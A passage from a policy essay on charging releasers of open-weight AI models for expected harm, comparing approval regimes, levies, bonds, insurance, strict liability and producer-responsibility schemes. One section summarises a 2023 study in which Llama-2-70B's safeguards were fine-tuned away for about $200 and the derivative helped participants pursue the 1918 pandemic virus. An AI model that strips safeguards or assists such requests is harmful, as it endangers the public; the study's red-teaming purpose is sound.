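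Mandatory testing followed by approval avoids the problem. The regulator limits the size of the trial, looks at the results, and then permits a full release or orders a withdrawal. In the model, this produces the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, while a tax at a fixed rate per user generally does not. A more complicated tax can match it by confiscating the developer's revenue whenever the developer chooses the wrong scale, but such a tax is effectively a permit system.

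Open weights fit a special case in which the developer cannot reverse the release. The best policy is then to allow a release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. The proof gives much less reason to prefer a ban to a tax here, because the difficulty with taxes came from the trial. A levy that exceeds what the release is worth to the developer stops the release just as a ban would.

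The bigger difficulty for a levy on open weights is that the model assumes the developer is a monopolist that charges users everything the algorithm is worth to them, so its revenue reflects the whole benefit. A releaser who gives the weights away doesn't collect the full benefit, so a levy equal to the expected harm can prevent a release that a regulator weighing all the benefits would approve. The government could subtract the benefits to other people from the levy, but it would then have to estimate them, as it would when deciding whether to approve a release.

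The same assumption matters for developers with limited funds. Guerreiro and colleagues cap the tax at the developer's sales revenue and assume, for this part, that everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on actual harm then fails because of the judgment-proof problem. A tax on expected harm still leads to the right final release decision, although trials are too large, and testing with approval still works perfectly. In this model, a developer that cannot pay the tax has an algorithm that does more harm than good, so nothing is lost if the developer withdraws. But if a university cannot give away a valuable model because it doesn't have $25 million for the levy, the public loses the model's benefits.

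Developers can still test an open-weight model before releasing the weights by first offering it on their own servers. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A hosted trial would show what strangers can do with the weights only if the testers could also fine-tune the model. A government could use the results to forbid the most dangerous releases and to set a levy for the rest.

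These results assume that society's estimate of the harm is the right standard. If the regulator is too pessimistic, approval and a levy will both block worthwhile releases. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out what happens when a competitor is about to publish something similar.

### Whether the first developer should pay more

Sammet and Wale proposed a different tax on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. It would apply to training and rise with the number of weights in a model and the amount of data. They aimed to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, and in their example, training a model the size of GPT-3 would incur a tax of $1 billion. Anyone who trained a model further would pay tax only on the new data. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 40 megabytes of text would incur a tax of about $900, so this proposal has the same weakness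 as a tax on compute.

A commenter replied that AI models are unlike cars, because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, while the first company to reach a new level of ability adds more risk than those that follow. Once GPT-5 exists, a heavy tax on models as capable as the original ChatGPT achieves little. The commenter suggested charging only models that are close to the most capable, and doubted that a tax was better than a permit when so few companies could be at the state of the art.

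An open-weight model should be compared with the best model that anyone can already download, not with closed models, which come with monitoring. Suppose that modified open models of a certain ability would cause $10 million of expected harm a year. Company A publishes the first one, and company B would publish an equally capable one four months later whatever A did. A's release brings the danger forward by four months, adding about $3.3 million of expected harm. B's release adds almost nothing, because A's model is already available. Over five years the expected harm is $50 million, but levies based on what each company added would raise only about $3.3 million, because each could truthfully say that the other would have published anyway.

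This happens because the example assumes B will release its model. If B also faces the levy, it might not publish first, and A should then pay for more than four months of harm. If B is in a country the tax office cannot reach, A's low figure is correct and a levy on A will achieve little.

A government could charge the full rate for the first open model in a capability tier and reduce the rate for later models in that tier to zero over about two years. Developers would have a reason to wait for somebody else to publish first. That delay could be useful if it gave people time to fix vulnerable systems, but companies would find it hard to predict a levy that depends on the order of publication.

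### Who could collect the levy

The American tax on vaccines applies to any taxable vaccine sold by its manufacturer, producer or importer, according to OpenJurist's *26 USC 4131*. The importer pays when the manufacturer is abroad. Model weights cross borders without an importer, so a government would have to look for the nearest equivalent to one.

The releaser is the best party to charge when it is a known company in the country. It has the test results, it controls the precautions, and the government can fine it for publishing without paying. The government can also enforce the levy against a foreign company with local offices or customers. It can do little to a foreign lab with neither, or to someone who uploads a model anonymously.

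A model repository such as Hugging Face could refuse to host a model above a certain capability until the releaser identified itself and showed a receipt for the levy. It could also pay the levy itself and recover the money from the releaser, but it would probably remove a foreign lab's free model rather than pay a $25 million bill for it. Users could then turn to a repository in another country or to file-sharing networks. A repository can automatically recognise an exact copy of a blocked file, but changing a single weight defeats that check. Sammet and Wale foresaw a similar trick and would count a model as new only if its training started from fresh weights. That rule helps against trivial copies, but applying it requires knowing how the model was trained.

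Cloud hosts have revenue, known customers and fixed premises, so a government could treat them like importers and make them pay the levy before offering a model whose releaser had not paid it. This could pressure foreign releasers that want business customers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that American companies widely use Chinese open models, and that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. That exclusion would leave American officials without an obvious source of test results for setting a levy. Charging cloud hosts also does nothing about an attacker who runs the model on a private machine.

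Leaked weights need a separate rule. A thief will not pay, and a developer that never meant to publish has gained nothing from the release. But if leaks were exempt, a releaser could avoid the levy by arranging one. The government could exempt developers that had met a security standard and reported the theft promptly, and charge the rest. That would encourage better security and reduce the temptation to hide a theft.

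None of these collection points covers every copy. The levy would work best on large domestic releasers, with cloud hosts paying it for foreign models that businesses use. Most anonymous releases would go uncharged.

### The American vaccine fund

The closest existing arrangement is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in the United States. In the 1980s, lawsuits over rare side effects drove some vaccine makers out of the market, and those that stayed raised their prices, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund to compensate injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless.

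People who claim a vaccine injury must apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. An official table lists injuries and the time within which symptoms must appear, and the programme presumes that the vaccine caused any injury that matches the table. For other injuries, the applicant has to prove the cause. Applicants who reject the result may still be able to sue. A tax on each dose pays for the programme.

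Congress originally set the tax according to risk. FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* gives the rates: $4.56 for vaccines with a whooping cough component, $4.44 for measles vaccines, 29 cents for polio and 6 cents for tetanus and diphtheria. Combination vaccines, new vaccines and changes in the recommended schedule made the risks harder to assess. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against.

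The government also had a financial reason to want lower rates, because it buys many vaccines itself. Pink Sheet's *Vaccine excise tax flat rate proposed by HHS would reduce industry payments* reported that an earlier plan for a flat 51 cents would have saved one federal programme $46.8 million in 1996. But health officials also said they couldn't calculate risk-based rates with reasonable precision, according to *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Setting accurate rates will be much harder for AI models than for vaccines, which had known side effects and had been used by very large numbers of people.

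The risk-based tax wasn't designed to encourage safer products, and it was the same for the old whole-cell whooping cough vaccine as for its safer replacement. Between 1992 and 1998, people filed 311 injury claims over the old vaccine and six over the new one, although the old one was also more common for much of that time. The old vaccine's share of doses fell from 92% to 12% over the same period. GAO attributes the decline to official recommendations and the government's decision to stop buying the old vaccine.

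The fund has remained solvent because vaccine injuries are rare and separate from one another. KFF reports that between 2006 and 2024 the programme found fewer than two claims per million doses eligible for compensation. By September 2025 the fund had paid out $4.89 billion and still held $4.66 billion. One $100 billion disaster would cost more than twenty times that balance. According to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary of the tax code, the government can pay claims only from the fund. The same rule for AI would leave most victims of such a disaster unpaid.

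The comparison also fails on causation. A vaccine injures the person who receives it, and a medical record shows which vaccine that was. Someone harmed by an attacker using AI may never learn which model the attacker used, and no table could presume which one it was. Even the vaccine injury table is politically disputed. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants it to cover more conditions, including autism, although KFF notes that no credible evidence links autism to vaccines. Autism is so common that adding it could bankrupt the fund.

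In return for the tax, the programme also greatly reduced vaccine makers' exposure to lawsuits. A releaser that pays a levy for the full expected harm and later has to compensate a victim pays twice for the same risk. Complete immunity would go too far, because the releaser would have no financial reason to take precautions that the tests do not measure. A reasonable compromise would protect only releasers that tested honestly and took due care.

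### What the revenue could pay for

The obvious use for the levy's revenue is to compensate victims of attacks, although it could realistically cover only smaller attacks. A jointly managed fund, like those that producers run for waste, could also pay this compensation.

Vaccine policy suggests other uses for the levy. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee's *Vaccine Safety* (1996) recommended a tax of five cents per vaccine component to pay for safety research. Officials later told GAO they supported using part of the fund's surplus to monitor injuries and study possible long-term effects. The equivalents for AI would be independent testing, research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and a system for recording which models criminals use. Those records would also help to correct future levies, because little evidence currently exists about harm from derivatives.

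Governments could also use the money to fix weaknesses in hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. The right amount to spend depends on how much harm the spending prevents, and might be more or less than the levy raises. In the $25 million example, the expected harm over five years is $50 million, so spending the entire levy on defences against that one attack makes sense only if it removes at least half of the risk. But better security would usually protect against other attacks too, which could easily justify the cost. The releaser's incentive comes from having to pay the levy, so it is the same however the government spends the money.

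## Bonds, compulsory insurance and strict liability

A levy takes the releaser's money permanently, even though most releases will never lead to a disaster. With an assurance bond, the releaser deposits money or a third party's guarantee before publishing, gets it back if no harm occurs within a set period, and forfeits it otherwise. The releaser of a harmless model then pays only the cost of tying up the money, and if a model does cause harm, the victims have a fund to claim against.

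### The terms of a bond

The idea of requiring a bond comes mainly from environmental economics. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed that a firm whose activity might damage the environment should deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it could do. A third party would keep the money in an interest-bearing account. If damage occurred, the bond would pay for repairs and compensation to the people harmed. The firm would recover the deposit and part of the interest only if it proved that the suspected damage had not happened and would not happen.

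In *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, Cornwell and Costanza (1994) add that a regulator would set the worst case with advice from independent scientists, and that the bond would specify how long the firm had to wait to get its money back. A firm that did some damage would get back whatever was left of the bond.

Neither paper concerns AI. To adapt the scheme to model weights, a legislature would have to decide how large the bond is, who holds it, what event forfeits it and when it is returned. The holder is easy to choose, since a government agency or an independent bank would do. The return date could be five years after the model's release, to match the period the levy covers.

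Defining the event that forfeits the bond is much harder. Costanza and Perrings put the burden of proof on the firm, but no releaser can prove that nobody has misused a private copy of its model, so it would never get the money back. If victims had to prove that a derivative harmed them, the releaser would nearly always get the money back, because victims seldom learn which model an attacker used. Cornwell and Costanza compare their bond to the deposit on a glass bottle. A customer who returns the bottle proves that it isn't litter, but a releaser has nothing it can return to prove that its model wasn't misused.

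Cornwell and Costanza tested bonds with a computer game. Each player ran an imaginary company for 60 simulated years and chose how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, players paid for pollution after it happened, and the charge for the same damage varied at random. At some point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond. In the preliminary results, players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. This is weak evidence for bonds because the bond always came second, after players had practised. The game also measured all the damage, which nobody can do for derivatives.

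### What happened with mines

*Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) reports that American law already requires financial guarantees from the operators of landfills, oil tankers, wells, nuclear power stations and mines. A firm can set cash aside, buy insurance or obtain a guarantee from a bank or a surety (a company that promises to pay if the firm defaults). Most programmes also let a firm comply by showing that it has enough assets.

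Coal mining has the most developed version. A 1977 federal law requires an operator to post a bond large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the operator doesn't. The regulator can return up to 60% of the bond once the operator has refilled and regraded the site, and holds the last part for at least five years after the final planting.

Boyd describes the results of setting aside too little money for cleanup. In 1986 Congress's auditors found that operators had not restored 39% of a sample of mine sites on federal land. One private group counted 557,000 abandoned mines nationwide and estimated that cleaning them up would cost $32 billion to $72 billion. Many of those mines closed before any bonding rule existed, so the figures are better evidence of the need for bonds than of their failure. Firms also went bankrupt or dissolved before anyone could collect from them, and environmental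 claims generally have no priority over other debts in bankruptcy.

Boyd thinks bonding rules have clearly improved matters, but finds that some regulators set bonds too low and some accept guarantees that are worth little when needed. One example is a company's promise to pay out of its own assets. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, three of the largest American coal producers, relied partly on such promises when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A government that let AI companies guarantee themselves would run the same risk.

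The mining record is only partly relevant to AI. A mine almost certainly needs restoring, an engineer can estimate the cost, and an inspector can see whether the operator has done the work. A disaster involving a derivative may never happen, and if it does, investigators may not be able to connect it with the release.

A bond closer to the mining kind would guarantee specific promises. The releaser might promise to report its test results honestly, to publish the same weights that the testers examined, and to pay for tests of popular derivatives for five years. An inspector could check whether it had kept these promises. The bond could be fairly small, since it would only need to make breaking them unprofitable, but it would compensate very few victims.

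### A $1 billion bond against a $100 billion loss

Suppose the government requires a bond of $1 billion, and a bank guarantees it for a fee of 2% a year. The releaser then pays $20 million a year, or $100 million over five years. As in the levy example, the chance of a $100 billion loss is 0.0001 each year.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total fees over five years | $100 million |
| Share of the loss that the bond covers | 1% |
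| Expected forfeit per year (0.0001 × $1 billion) | $0.1 million |
| Expected harm per year (0.0001 × $100 billion) | $10 million |

The releaser pays four times the $25 million levy, and there is only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that victims will receive anything. Almost all the money goes to the bank. The bank bases its fee mainly on whether the releaser could repay it if the bond is forfeited, so a rich company with a dangerous model may pay less than a small laboratory with a safer one.

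The bond does little for safety either. If the releaser halves the probability of disaster, it saves $50,000 a year in expected forfeits, while society saves $5 million. The releaser may already have even that small incentive without the bond, because a company worth $50 billion that expects to pay for the harm it causes has no more at stake after lodging a $1 billion bond. The bond mainly changes the behaviour of firms that might otherwise dissolve, hide their assets or leave the country.

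A larger bond would not help, because the fee is 2% of the bond and the expected forfeit is 0.01%, so the fee is 200 times the expected forfeit at any size. Covering the worst case, as Costanza and Perrings propose, would require a $100 billion bond. The releaser would pay $2 billion a year to guard against expected harm of $10 million a year, and might not find a bank willing to guarantee the bond.

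Bonds make more sense for smaller, more frequent harms. If there were a 10% annual chance of $5 million in provable damage, a $5 million bond would cost $100,000 a year in fees, and the expected forfeit would be $500,000 a year. For very rare and very large harms, a bond ties up a lot of money that will almost never be needed, and it would run out almost at once if the harm occurred.

### A 2023 proposal for catastrophe insurance

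An insurer doesn't have to set aside the full amount of every policy it sells, because most policyholders won't claim in the same year. In principle, insurance can therefore cover a rare loss more cheaply than a bond.

The clearest proposal to apply it to open weights is in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), which begins with an exercise at MIT. Seventeen participants, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in biology, had between one and three hours to find out how someone might obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. They used Meta's published version of Llama-2-70B side by side with a derivative whose makers had fine-tuned the safeguards away. The fine-tuning cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million for the original training. Participants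 had to state that they meant harm, so that a model with working safeguards would refuse.

The original version refused almost every time, and the derivative nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered everything needed, though one came very close. All but one of the participants found the derivative much more useful than the original. The derivative also invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of time. Gopal and colleagues had spent about $20 training it further on virology papers, but this made no appreciable difference to its ability.

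The exercise shows that removing safeguards was cheap and that the modified model then complied. It doesn't show how much the model added to what the participants could have found without it, because they could also search the web and there was no control group with only the internet. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was otherwise unobtainable, only that a model makes it quicker to find and easier to understand. That is plausible, but measuring it would take a control group. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because open models have improved greatly since Llama 2.

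The legal proposal doesn't depend on that exercise. Lawmakers would first set a threshold for catastrophe, measured in deaths, economic damage or both. Anyone who released a model's weights would then be liable for foreseeable damage above that threshold, whoever caused it. The same would apply to a developer that let the weights leak or failed to prevent their theft. Releasers would have to insure against this liability and would face severe criminal penalties if they published without insurance.

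Premiums would rise with the model's dangerous abilities. A model with no feasible path to a catastrophe would cost nothing to insure, so most small models would avoid the charge without a special exemption. Gopal and colleagues would not have the government specify the tests for these abilities. Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the risk, so a releaser would have reason to hire the most convincing testers it could find.

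A levy based on a developer's own tests discourages testing, because each alarming result raises the bill. The insurance scheme partly solves this problem, since a developer that refuses to test also pays more. However, the proposal would make a releaser liable only if there were evidence that the risk was known, which weakens the effect because a developer that commissions few tests creates less evidence against itself.

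The proposal doesn't address another difficulty with published weights. Liability insurance usually runs for a year at a time, and an insurer that becomes alarmed can decline to renew, but the releaser cannot withdraw the model. The law would therefore have to require a single policy lasting several years from the day of release, and the insurer would have to price it without knowing how much fine-tuning methods might improve.

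### The nuclear model

Gopal and colleagues take their principle from nuclear power, where a plant's owner is strictly liable for accidents, meaning it pays regardless of fault. They would let lawmakers cap a releaser's liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does. Congress passed that act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the act combined strict liability for operators with private and public insurance and a government backstop.

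The act now provides two layers of coverage. Each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together the layers come to about $16 billion, which caps the industry's liability for one accident. Congress has to decide what to do about any costs above that.

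Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so it ties up little money, and each owner owes its share even if its own reactors are perfectly safe. This makes it different from both a bond and ordinary insurance. The arrangement works because the government licenses every reactor, knows who owns it and can collect from the owner. The government could not easily make a Chinese laboratory contribute to the cost of an attack that used an American company's weights.

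A legal cap on liability can increase what a company has at stake. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) points out that a company's wealth already limits its liability in practice. A cap well above that wealth, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, is therefore an improvement. For a firm worth $1 billion, an insured cap of $10 billion would increase the amount at risk tenfold. If the annual chance of a disaster were 0.0001, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $1 million a year. For a $100 billion loss, that is only a tenth of the expected annual harm, but it is ten times the $0.1 million the firm would expect to lose each year without insurance.

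The same paper would make the developer's liability exclusive, as in nuclear law, where victims claim against the plant's operator, not its suppliers. Exclusive liability reduces litigation and makes the risk easier to insure. Applied literally to derivatives, it would free from liability both the hobbyist who stripped out the safeguards and a company that carelessly fine-tuned a model for its own business. A scheme for open weights would have to keep both liable.

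In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil opposes liability caps, arguing that they make sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Once damages exceed the cap, a company has no financial reason to make a disaster less severe. Nuclear regulators can make up for this because they know how to keep a reactor safe, but Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to write equivalent rules for the most advanced AI.

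His alternative is punitive damages after near misses, and the size of the harms they could deal with depends on how common near misses are. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, such damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, the limit would be ten times that loss. The lower figure seems more realistic for derivatives, whose near misses may go unnoticed.

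### The ARCH Act

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a draft bill that American states could adopt. It was published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The bill relies on strict liability alone. It treats developing and releasing the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that includes blasting with dynamite.

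It applies only to catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, in one event or over 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months

A releaser is strictly liable for any such harm that a derivative of its model causes within five years of the release, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The releaser is liable even for deliberate misuse, which is the main difference from the Rhode Island bill, where a user's criminal intent protects the developer. An attack on one hospital would probably fall below the thresholds unless many patients died, but a derivative that shut down a region's power grid would almost certainly exceed them.

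Only a "frontier AI developer" is liable, which requires a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure stands in brackets in the draft, so each state could choose its own. It excludes a surprising number of strong models. Take a model with 55 billion active parameters, like Amazon's Ergo, and assume that its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

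which is a tenth of the floor. A developer that had never trained anything larger could release this model without coming under the bill, however dangerous its derivatives proved to be.

The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), applies the floor to the model, but the text of the bill applies it to the developer. Under the bill, a company that has ever trained a model above the floor is also liable for its smaller models if they are capable of catastrophic harm. A legislature would need to choose between these versions.

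The bill exempts universities, users, cloud hosts, distributors and companies that build products on a model, unless they belong to the same corporate group as its developer. Other laws still apply to the exempt parties. Cloud hosts are among the easiest parties to collect a levy from, so the bill differs from a levy in who pays as well as when. Developers cannot use contracts to pass their liability on to smaller customers. The bill makes every frontier developer that contributed to a harmful model liable for the whole loss, which matters most when a derivative has several parent models.

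The bill doesn't require a bond, insurance or any other payment before harm occurs, so it does nothing about releasers who couldn't pay a judgment against them. The institute's summary describes harms too large for any "victim, deployer, or insurer" to absorb, and most developers couldn't absorb them either.

### Insurance without liability

The obvious remedy is to add compulsory insurance to a bill like this one. Compulsory insurance without clear liability would achieve very little, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told a group advising California in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. The group's draft had suggested that encouraging insurance could make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

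Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes. If a company will never owe anything, it has no reason to buy a policy. If the state forces it to buy one, the insurer will rarely pay, and the premium will not reflect how dangerous the product is.

Liability insurance covers harm from a derivative only when the releaser can be held liable. A $1 billion policy against a disaster with an annual probability of 0.0001 has an expected payout of $100,000 a year if the releaser is always liable. If victims could trace the model and win in court only one time in twenty, the expected payout would fall to $5,000, and a safeguard that halved the risk would save the insurer $2,500. The proposal by Gopal and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it would create the liability and the insurance together, but somebody would still have to identify the model.

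Weil and Arnold also reject the levy. They call a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, and they expect courts to be able to attribute most AI harms to particular systems. Both points have some force for a company that runs its own model and keeps records of its use, but attribution is much less reliable for an anonymous copy. An insurer also has to estimate the risk in advance. It will lose its own money if its estimate is too low, which is a good reason to prefer that estimate to an official's, but it may decline to cover the risk.

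### What insurers will cover

As of late 2026, insurers cover some AI risks, but only for small amounts compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. Munich Re, a leading reinsurer, sells a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, said in the same report that the largest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. In 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for the rest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*.

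Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the filing for its stock market listing, which IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* dates to 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that, according to the company, no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning alone would prove little, because companies list every conceivable risk in such filings, but insurers describe the market in the same way.

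Some insurers are also preparing to stop covering generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for it in January 2026. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage or advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

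A filing only permits the insurer to use the exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk sits in policies that neither include nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risk separately.

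Insurers fear many claims at once more than one large claim. *The coverage gap*, published by aicentral, reports that an Aon executive said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. A fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurance would then lose its usual advantage over a bond, because the policyholders whose premiums were meant to cover other people's losses would be claiming too. Popular open-weight models carry the same risk, because a single method of stripping the safeguards can work on every copy.

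No insurer appears to sell a policy that covers a releaser for harm caused by derivatives other people make. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only a model the customer has declared, and only when it is used for its declared purpose. A copy that someone has renamed, modified and used to attack a power grid would meet neither condition.

A law that required $1 billion of cover would therefore stop most releases today, unless it exempted companies rich enough to insure themselves. Shavell's objection to minimum asset requirements applies here too, because the law would exclude releasers who could easily pay for the expected harm. A requirement of $50 million might be feasible, but that amount would cover 0.05% of a $100 billion loss.

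The market for AI insurance may grow. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares it to the market for cyberattack insurance. Ordinary policies first covered cyberattacks by default, then excluded them, and finally a specialised market developed. That history makes it likely that companies will be able to insure against ordinary AI failures, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophes, for which insurers have no loss records.

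### When the money is due and who sets the price

The bond, compulsory insurance and strict liability alone differ in ways that matter most when the releaser cannot pay.

| | When the releaser pays | Who judges the risk | If the releaser becomes insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance bond | A deposit or yearly fee from the day of release | The regulator sets the amount; a bank judges mainly the releaser's credit | Victims can still claim up to the amount of the bond |
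| Compulsory insurance | A premium from the day of release | The insurer, though the regulator sets the minimum cover | The insurer pays up to the limit, if the releaser was liable |
| Strict liability alone | After a judgment or settlement | The releaser beforehand; a court assesses the actual harm | Victims compete with other creditors for what remains |

Insurance looks best in the table because a party with money at stake judges the danger of the model itself. But an insurer covers losses only up to the policy limit, so it should charge the same for $1 billion of cover on two models that are equally likely to cause harm, even if one could do $2 billion of damage and the other $100 billion. Compulsory insurance also still requires the regulator to estimate harm because, as Weil observes, the law can't say how much cover a developer must buy until somebody has estimated the largest loss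 its system is likely to cause.

A legislature could combine strict liability with compulsory insurance up to the limit insurers will sell, and charge a levy only for the expected harm above it. If releasers could buy $5 billion of cover, the remaining $95 billion of a $100 billion loss would have an expected cost of $9.5 million a year, or $4.75 million if this release accounts for half of the risk. The releaser would not pay twice for the same harm, and officials could use the insurer's tests as a starting point for setting the levy, but they would have to price the part of the risk that insurers had refused to price.

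## Extended producer responsibility

Extended producer responsibility (EPR) makes producers finance or manage what happens to their products after sale. Governments use it mainly for waste such as packaging, electronics, tyres and cars. It usually deals with more predictable costs than a levy or an insurance premium, both of which depend on an estimate of a disaster that may never happen.

### The Swedish origin

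Thomas Lindhqvist, a Swedish researcher, introduced extended producer responsibility (EPR) in a 1990 report to Sweden's environment ministry. At the time, local authorities and consumers dealt with discarded products, so manufacturers had little reason to make them easier to recycle. Lindhqvist's *Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production* (2000) defines EPR as a principle for improving products over their whole life by extending the manufacturer's responsibilities, especially to taking back, recycling and disposing of the products.

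Extended producer responsibility can make a manufacturer liable for proven environmental damage. It can also require the manufacturer to pay for collection and disposal, handle old products itself, or supply information about its products' environmental properties. The manufacturer may also keep ownership of a product throughout its life.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes financial duties from operational ones. Under financial extended producer responsibility (EPR), public authorities collect the waste and producers reimburse them, according to the OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2024). Under operational EPR, producers both organise and pay for collection and recycling. Producers can carry out either duty individually, for their own products only, or collectively with their competitors. The OECD's *Extended producer responsibility* (2016) reports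 that most choose a collective scheme.

### How a collective scheme works

In a collective scheme, producers pay a shared producer responsibility organisation, which arranges for the collection and treatment of the waste. The fee usually depends on the weight and material of what each producer sells, so the organisation doesn't need to trace waste back to individual producers. At a hypothetical rate of €0.50 per kilogram, a company that sells ten million 30-gram bottles owes €150,000.

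A company that makes the bottle easier to recycle without changing its weight still pays the same fee, so some schemes vary the fee with the product's design, a practice known as eco-modulation. They give a discount for good designs, add a penalty for bad ones, or divide products into finer categories with different rates.

Cars are harder to charge for, because they last well over 15 years on average and nobody knows what scrapping them will cost. The manufacturer may also no longer exist by then. Lindhqvist describes a solution that he and his colleague Erik Rydén developed with the Swedish car industry. The manufacturer would pay an estimated amount into a common fund when it sold the car, and the fund would invest the money and keep a separate account for each manufacturer. After the car was scrapped, the fund would return any surplus or bill the manufacturer for any shortfall. If the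 manufacturer no longer existed, the shortfall would be covered either by insurance that all the fund's members paid for or by the members themselves.

### Whether fees changed the products

EPR has been better at collecting waste than at changing products. Collection of electronic waste in the EU rose by about 65% between 2012 and 2021, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025), although 24 member states missed their targets. The evaluation also finds that the EU's rules provide little incentive for more sustainable design.

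There is little evidence that varied fees help, although they should. EuRIC (2025), which represents European recyclers, calls the fees' impact on the design of electronics relatively low. Heffernan (2023), in *Lessons from France*, reports similar disappointment among people involved in the French packaging scheme. Reid Lifset, who studies these policies, told the trade publication Resource Recycling that hardly anyone evaluates them after they start. Recycling rates alone do not show that a scheme worked, because they may rise for other reasons, such as commodity prices.

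Low fees may partly explain the disappointment. *Testing Eco-Modulation Policy Incentives* (Erdmann and Walkowitz, 2025) cites estimates that the fees for household appliances are roughly 1% to 2% of the price. On a €500 fridge, a 30% discount on such a fee is worth €1.50 to €3, which will rarely pay for a redesign.

Erdmann and Walkowitz also ran an experiment with 377 people who had management experience in industry. Each played a manager who chose a product's weight and how sustainable its design was, on a scale from 1 to 3. More sustainable designs earned the player less money. The researchers bought carbon certificates according to the players' choices, so those choices had real environmental consequences.

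| Fee scheme | Average design score | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | 2.05 | 1.97 kg |
| Fee by weight | 2.01 | 1.66 kg |
| Discount for good design | 2.72 | 1.97 kg |
| Penalty for bad design | 2.65 | 2.05 kg |
| Finer categories | 2.60 | 1.98 kg |

In the experiment, a fee based on weight led players to make lighter products but not better designs, while all three fees based on design improved the designs by a similar amount. This is good evidence that people respond to a clear incentive, but weaker evidence about real companies. The players could get a better design by choosing it, whereas a company that releases a model has to invent safeguards that may not work. Under the finer categories, the lower fee also cancelled the whole extra cost of choosing a better design.

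### Sellers nobody can find

Some producers also never register with waste schemes. A seller abroad can ship electronics directly to European customers through an online marketplace and pay nothing towards disposal. The Commission concludes that the EU's rules have failed to make all producers, particularly online sellers, meet their obligations.

The usual proposal is to make an intermediary responsible. EUbusiness reports that two industry groups suggested making online sellers and fulfilment houses, which store and ship goods for other companies, take on the producer's duties for unregistered firms. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, published *Rewiring Producer Responsibility for E-Waste* (2026), which also calls for an end to free riding by online sellers. In *Extended Producer Responsibility and Online Marketplaces*, eBay argues that a marketplace knows only what sellers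 declare and cannot check it independently. It asks for a central database of registered producers and a better system for reporting and removing listings. eBay has an interest in avoiding heavier duties, but it is right that a company that never handles the goods can't inspect them.

A model repository can inspect what it hosts more easily than eBay can, because it holds the files and could test them. But it has less power over uploaders. A seller banned from eBay loses sales, while an anonymous hobbyist who gives away a derivative loses nothing if banned and can open another account. Duties on repositories would therefore work better against businesses than against anonymous hobbyists.

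### A version for open weights

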